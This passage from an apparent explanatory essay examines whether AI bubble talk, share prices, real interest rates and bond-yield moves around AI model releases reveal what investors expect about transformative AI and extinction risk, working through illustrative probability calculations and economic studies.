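A bubble would bring the estimated danger below 2% only if bubbles were about 18 times as likely around disappointing technologies as around transformative ones. If 90% of disappointing technologies had bubbles, for example, only 5% of transformative ones could. That is hard to believe, because railways and the internet were both transformative and both had bubbles.

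A critic who accepts the 30% and 90%, and so treats a bubble as strong evidence that AI is weak, must also treat fair prices as strong evidence that it is powerful. With those inputs, learning that AI was not a bubble should raise the estimate of the danger from 10.5% to 17.6%, but few critics say that fair prices would make them much more worried.

Sorescu and colleagues found bubbles around 73% of major innovations, which suggests that 30% is too low for transformative ones. The chance of a bubble around a technology that disappoints is mostly guesswork. There is even less historical evidence for the 20% and 1% estimates of danger, which depend on whether people can control very capable AI. Yet these estimates matter more to the result. Lowering the estimated danger from transformative AI from 20% to 5% would cut the overall estimate from 10.5% to 3%, a bigger drop than either bubble calculation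 produced.

The example also treats a bubble only as evidence about what AI can do. If overpaying rushes development, it could make transformative AI more dangerous. Suppose it raises that danger from 20% to 25%. With the first row's inputs, the overall danger given a bubble is then about 12.1%, higher than before the person learned of the bubble.

### A huge boom and an overpriced one

Someone who calls AI a bubble is claiming both that investors are putting enormous sums into it and that they are paying too much. These two claims can shift an estimate of AI's danger in opposite directions.

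Suppose a boom as large as this one has a 50% chance of happening if AI is transformative and a 20% chance if it isn't. Someone who thought AI had a 50% chance of being transformative before learning of the boom should raise that to about 71% (odds of 5:2). Their estimate of the danger rises from 10.5% to 14.6%. Now suppose they learn that the boom is overpriced, which is true of 60% of such booms when the technology is transformative and 80% when it isn't. Their probability that AI is transformative falls to about 65% (odds of 15:8), and their estimate of the danger falls to 13.4%, which is still above the original 10.5%.

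Most people have already heard about the boom, and if they took it into account when they settled on 50%, they shouldn't count it again. Only the overpricing is new to them, and it should lower their estimate, as in the first two rows of the table. So two sensible people can read the same headline about an AI bubble and revise their estimates in opposite directions.

The size of the overpricing matters too. Nvidia was still worth about $3 trillion on 20 November 2026, even after its shares had almost halved. Investors who pay that much still expect AI companies to buy large numbers of chips.

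### Why nobody can profit from predicting extinction

A high share price can reflect hopes about AI, but prices are much less able to reflect a fear of extinction, because an investor who correctly predicts extinction would not be alive to collect the profit.

Investors normally profit from bad news by selling short. A short seller borrows a share, sells it for $100, buys it back for $40 when the price has fallen, returns it and keeps $60. This works well if the company goes bankrupt, but not if everyone dies, because both the short seller and anyone who could pay them would be dead.

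Moving money into something safer doesn't help either. Suppose a share will be worth $110 next year and a government bond $105, but there is a 10% chance that humanity goes extinct first and both become worthless. That chance cuts the average payoff of each by 10%, to $99 and $94.50. The share's average payoff is still about 4.8% higher than the bond's, so fear of extinction, however strong, gives an investor no reason to sell one and buy the other.

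Investors can price a catastrophe that would spare some of their assets. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) cites a study of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, in which shares fell further for American companies whose headquarters were more exposed to the missiles. Traders who feared for one city could sell shares in its companies and buy shares in companies elsewhere, but they could buy nothing to guard against a catastrophe that threatened everyone.

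The paper gives other reasons to distrust AI share prices as a guide to AI timelines. A government might seize a company that built transformative AI, the company might have promised to give its profits away, or it might have no public shares. The last problem was bigger in 2023, when investors couldn't buy Anthropic on a stock exchange.

Faster growth can lower share prices, because it can raise the return that investors require. Suppose this required return is 1% plus twice the economy's growth rate. If the economy grows at 2% a year, and a share will pay $5 next year with payments growing at the same rate as the economy after that, investors require 5% and the share is worth 5 ÷ (0.05 − 0.02), or about $167. If growth rises to 5%, they require 11% and the share is worth 5 ÷ (0.11 − 0.05), or about $83.

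Investors might also pay high prices for AI shares because they fear AI. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, suggests that they buy the shares partly as insurance. In Chen's model, a sudden leap in AI makes the economy 50% bigger but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household consumes 25% less. AI shares do well in that event, so households pay extra for them, just as people pay more for fire insurance than they expect to get back. If such a leap has a 1% chance each year, AI shares cost roughly twice as much relative to their dividends as other shares do. A risk of extinction reduces this premium, because the insurance would not pay out if humanity went extinct.

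If Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, is right, some apparent overpricing is a sensible precaution. That would weaken step 2 of the five-step argument, which blames high prices on exaggerated claims. The idea is reasonable, but the doubling depends on invented inputs. AI agents wrote all of the paper except the preface, in which Chen warns that one of the other results is wrong as written.

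### The interest-rate argument

Someone who expects extinction gains nothing by switching from shares to bonds, but they do have a reason to save less and spend more now. If enough people did this, interest rates would rise, because lenders would have to offer more to attract savings. In a post that came before their paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that this makes real interest rates (interest rates after subtracting inflation) a better guide than share prices. They use a standard formula:

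r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the rate of economic growth. The term ρ measures how much people prefer having things now rather than later, and includes the chance that they won't live until then. The term σ measures how much people want to keep their consumption steady over time.

Suppose ρ, the rate at which people discount the future, is 1%, and σ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, is 1. With growth of 2%, the real interest rate is 3%. If people expect AI to raise growth to 30%, the rate should be 31%, because people who will soon be rich have little reason to save. If growth stays at 2% but people see a 5% chance of extinction each year, ρ rises to about 6% and the interest rate to about 8%. Expecting rapid growth and expecting extinction therefore both raise the interest rate.

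Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct next year. If they took out a one-year $10 loan at a real interest rate of zero, on average they would expect to repay only $5. They would want to borrow until the rate reached 100%, when they would owe $20 with a 50% chance of having to repay it, or $10 on average.

Chow and colleagues put several AI timelines into a fuller version of the formula. They assumed that transformative AI would cause extinction 15% of the time and growth of 30% a year otherwise. Without transformative AI, the real interest rate on a 30-year loan would be 2.8%. The timelines would raise it by these amounts:

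| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real interest rate |
| --- | --- |
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 percentage points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | about 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

The actual American rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. They concluded that either transformative AI was probably not close or investors were badly wrong. If investors were wrong, anyone who bet on higher rates could make a lot of money.

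Data give some support to the formula's link between growth and interest rates. Using forecasts for up to 89 countries, the paper found that when expected growth rose by one percentage point, real interest rates rose by about half a point on average. But expected growth never explained more than 27% of the variation in rates, and usually explained far less. The evidence on extinction is indirect. When a new AIDS treatment in Malawi led people to expect longer lives, they saved more and spent more on education. This supports the idea that people save less when they expect to die sooner, though people facing an illness may behave differently from investors thinking about AI.

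The formula also leaves things out. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on an economics blog, objects that "economic growth" is not a single thing. If AI creates wonderful new products, for example, people might want to save to buy them later. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could break the link between growth and interest rates, but not the link between extinction risk and interest rates.

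Real interest rates have risen since 2022. 金融界's *AI抛售风暴之下* (2026) reports that at the end of November 2026, bond prices implied inflation of 2.15% a year over the next decade. Ten-year American government bonds yielded 5.08% two days later, so the ten-year real rate was about 2.9%, up from 1.6% at the end of 2022. That rise of 1.3 points is close to the effect the table gives for a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043, although the table is for 30-year loans.

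But higher real rates have many other possible explanations. *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise* (Yasmin, 2026) reports that a strategist at JPMorgan Private Bank thinks investors may expect AI to make the economy more productive. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) links higher real rates to the huge quantity of bonds that AI companies and governments are selling. When companies borrow to build data centres, they push rates up whether or not their AI works.

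Economists could compare these explanations in the autumn of 2026, when AI shares fell, because high rates caused by optimism about AI or by AI companies' borrowing should have fallen too. At first they did. *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields* (Yardeni, 2026) reports that the ten-year yield fell by 0.09 points on 15 October, even though two inflation reports were worse than expected. But frightened investors often buy government bonds when shares fall, whatever they think of AI, and this also lowers yields. *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (Brooks, 2026) found that the much bigger fall in AI shares in early November had essentially no effect on long-term yields, and blamed high rates on government deficits.

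Real rates then rose while AI shares were still falling. Expected inflation fell during November while the ten-year yield rose, so the real rate probably rose by a quarter to half a point. MarketWatch's *The bond market now has an even bigger fear* (2026) attributes the first part of the rise to investors expecting the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates to fight inflation. That explanation is more likely than the alternative that the Riemann proof had convinced bond investors that explosive growth was near.

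Even if economists could remove every other influence on interest rates, they could learn very little about danger from them. When Chow and colleagues raised the chance that transformative AI causes extinction from 0% to 100% in their model, the 30-year rate rose only from 5.8% to 6.3%. Investors certain that AI would cause extinction would therefore produce almost the same rate as investors certain that it would go well.

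### Bond yields around AI model releases

Economists can avoid some of these problems by looking at short periods around news about AI. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, revised July 2026) examines US government bonds before and after 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. If the releases made investors expect explosive growth or extinction, yields should have risen.

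Yields fell instead, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. A fall of 0.1 percentage points raises the price of a bond that makes its only payment in ten years by about 1%, a large move for one of the most heavily traded markets in the world.

The evidence that this was more than luck is decent but not overwhelming. Andrews and Farboodi picked a random set of dates 5,000 times, with the same number in each year as the real releases. After they corrected for testing many bonds at once, chance alone would produce a change as large as the real one about 4% of the time over a window of 15 trading days on each side of a release, and about 13% of the time over 30 days on each side.

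The pattern was clearer when the researchers grouped the releases by forecasters' reactions. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date of general AI moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13. Yields fell mainly around the 17, a result that chance would produce less than 1% of the time over the shorter window. The falls were broadly similar when the researchers left out any single release or accounted for other economic news. Their first draft, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), used releases from 2023 and 2024. The 2025 releases gave results in the same direction, though less precise. Share prices were less informative, since neither Nvidia's shares nor the S&P 500 moved consistently around the releases.

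The result is very strange when interpreted with the interest-rate formula. It implies that each new model made investors expect slower growth in consumption, or made them think that extinction and limitless wealth were both less likely. If the change in those two probabilities explained the whole result, the average release lowered investors' estimate of the yearly chance of either outcome by 0.098 percentage points, or 2.93 points over all 30 releases. Their estimate must then have started at 2.93% a year or more, unless other news kept raising it between releases. A 2.93% yearly chance adds up to about 26% over a decade, and it is hard to believe that bond investors thought the danger or the promise was that great in 2022.

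Andrews and Farboodi also tested part of this reading. Extinction would make an ordinary government bond and an inflation-linked one equally worthless, so a change in the chance of extinction should not change the ratio of their prices. The ratio did change around the releases, at least for bonds with nine or more years to maturity, so fading fear of extinction can't be the whole explanation.

Other economists have explained how good news about AI could lower yields without lowering growth. Ricardo Caballero, whom Andrews and Farboodi cite, suggests that AI enriches people who were already wealthy, and that they save much of the gain. In a paper by Caleb Maresca, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI makes shareholders rich, while people who rely on wages and safe bonds save more because they worry about becoming poorer. Growth rises from 2% to 11%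 a year, yet the interest rate on safe loans falls to nearly zero. Maresca had earlier argued nearly the opposite in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), where households race to build up wealth before AI arrives and push rates up. Both results can be right under their own assumptions, so we can't tell from theory alone which way rates should move.

*U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Hanno Lustig, Kung and Paron, argues that faster growth makes the American government a safer borrower. If productivity grew 0.1 points a year more slowly for a decade, the government would lose $572 billion in revenue, but its mandatory spending would fall by only $43 billion. Faster growth should therefore improve its finances, and investors would accept a lower yield. If so, insurance against an American default should become cheaper around AI releases,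 but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear sign that it did.

The pattern is harder to interpret across a wider set of releases. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) covers 47 models, 23 of them open-weight. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around the release of closed models, as in the original study, but rose by about 0.1 points around open ones, so together the effects roughly cancelled out. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that brought forward the forecast date of general AI and releases that pushed it back, which conflicts with Andrews and Farboodi's clearest result.

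Bond yields may respond differently to open models because investors expect those models to spread AI's profits more widely, or to make more companies borrow money to use AI. Investors could also fear open models, since anyone can remove a downloaded model's safeguards. But open and closed models are similar technology, so the difference suggests that yields respond at least partly to who makes money from AI. Andrews and Farboodi's study is good evidence that investors take AI's effect on the whole economy seriously, but very weak evidence about whether they fear extinction.

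### Whether investors have thought about it

A price reflects only information that someone has traded on. One reader argued in a reply to Chow and colleagues that traders' heads "don't contain any probability for transformative AI at all." If so, low interest rates don't mean that investors have considered fast AI progress and rejected it.

This objection was stronger when the post appeared in early 2023 than it is now. By 2026 policymakers at the Federal Reserve were debating what AI would do to interest rates, according to Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), and Anthropic had warned its investors about extinction. But investors' public discussion is mostly about productivity and borrowing, and an investor can think hard about both without considering how the risk of extinction should affect the price of a 30-year bond.

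Other readers replied that anyone who spots a neglected risk can make money from it, so important risks shouldn't stay neglected for long. Markets can be very good at uncovering secrets. Chow and colleagues describe how the economist Armen Alchian worked out in the 1950s that hydrogen bombs used lithium, because shares in lithium producers had risen 461% after the tests while shares in producers of radioactive metals had stayed flat. But buyers of lithium shares could expect to be alive to sell them, and investors who foresee a catastrophe that would kill them may not live to collect their profits.

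Covid-19 is a closer comparison. Some people on the forum were preparing for a pandemic by late January or early February 2020, but American shares only began to crash around 20 February. One reader saw this as a clear failure of markets. Another pointed out that 21 February was the first day on which at least three countries besides China each reported ten or more new cases, so investors may have been waiting for reasonable evidence that the virus was spreading. Even if the first reader is right, investors were only a few weeks late. They still had time to react to the pandemic, but a sudden loss of control over AI might not give them that long.

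Investors who fear extinction may also lack the money to affect prices. One reader noted that the trading firm Jane Street doesn't make multi-year bets on interest rates, so a trader there who wanted to make one would have to leave and find backers with at least hundreds of millions of dollars. Even $500 million is less than 0.002% of the American government bond market, which is worth about $32 trillion. Larger investors would have to make the same bet to move prices, and they might not share the fear.

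The bet is also risky for someone who is right. A fund of very long-term bonds loses about 60% of its value if interest rates rise by three points, so a trader who has sold it short makes a large profit. But if rates first fall by one point, the fund gains about 20%, and the trader's backers may withdraw their money before the prediction comes true. To profit from a bet on extinction, the trader needs other investors to become frightened early enough to leave time to spend the winnings. If AI kills everyone without warning, the trader makes nothing because rates won't have risen beforehand.

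People who worry about AI can borrow money and spend it now without needing other investors to change their minds, but most of them would gain little. A 10% chance of extinction over ten years is about 1% a year, which justifies paying only about one extra percentage point of interest. Most personal loans have interest rates several points higher than the government's. People who fear extinction also have good reasons to plan for survival, since their savings and debts will matter only if they survive. So even many sincerely worried people might barely affect interest rates.

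How reassuring today's interest rates are therefore depends on whether investors have thought about transformative AI and can move prices. Suppose, again for illustration, that rates would certainly be as low as today's if transformative AI were not coming within 30 years. If it were coming, the chance of rates this low would be 10% if investors were paying attention and 100% if they were not. Someone who starts with a 50% estimate that it is coming, and thinks there is a 90% chance that investors are paying attention, should lower that estimate to 16%. If they think the chance of attention is 20%, they should lower it only to 45%. Using the earlier figures for the danger, 20% if transformative AI comes in that time and 1% if it doesn't, the overall danger falls from 10.5% to about 4.0% in the first case and 9.6% in the second.
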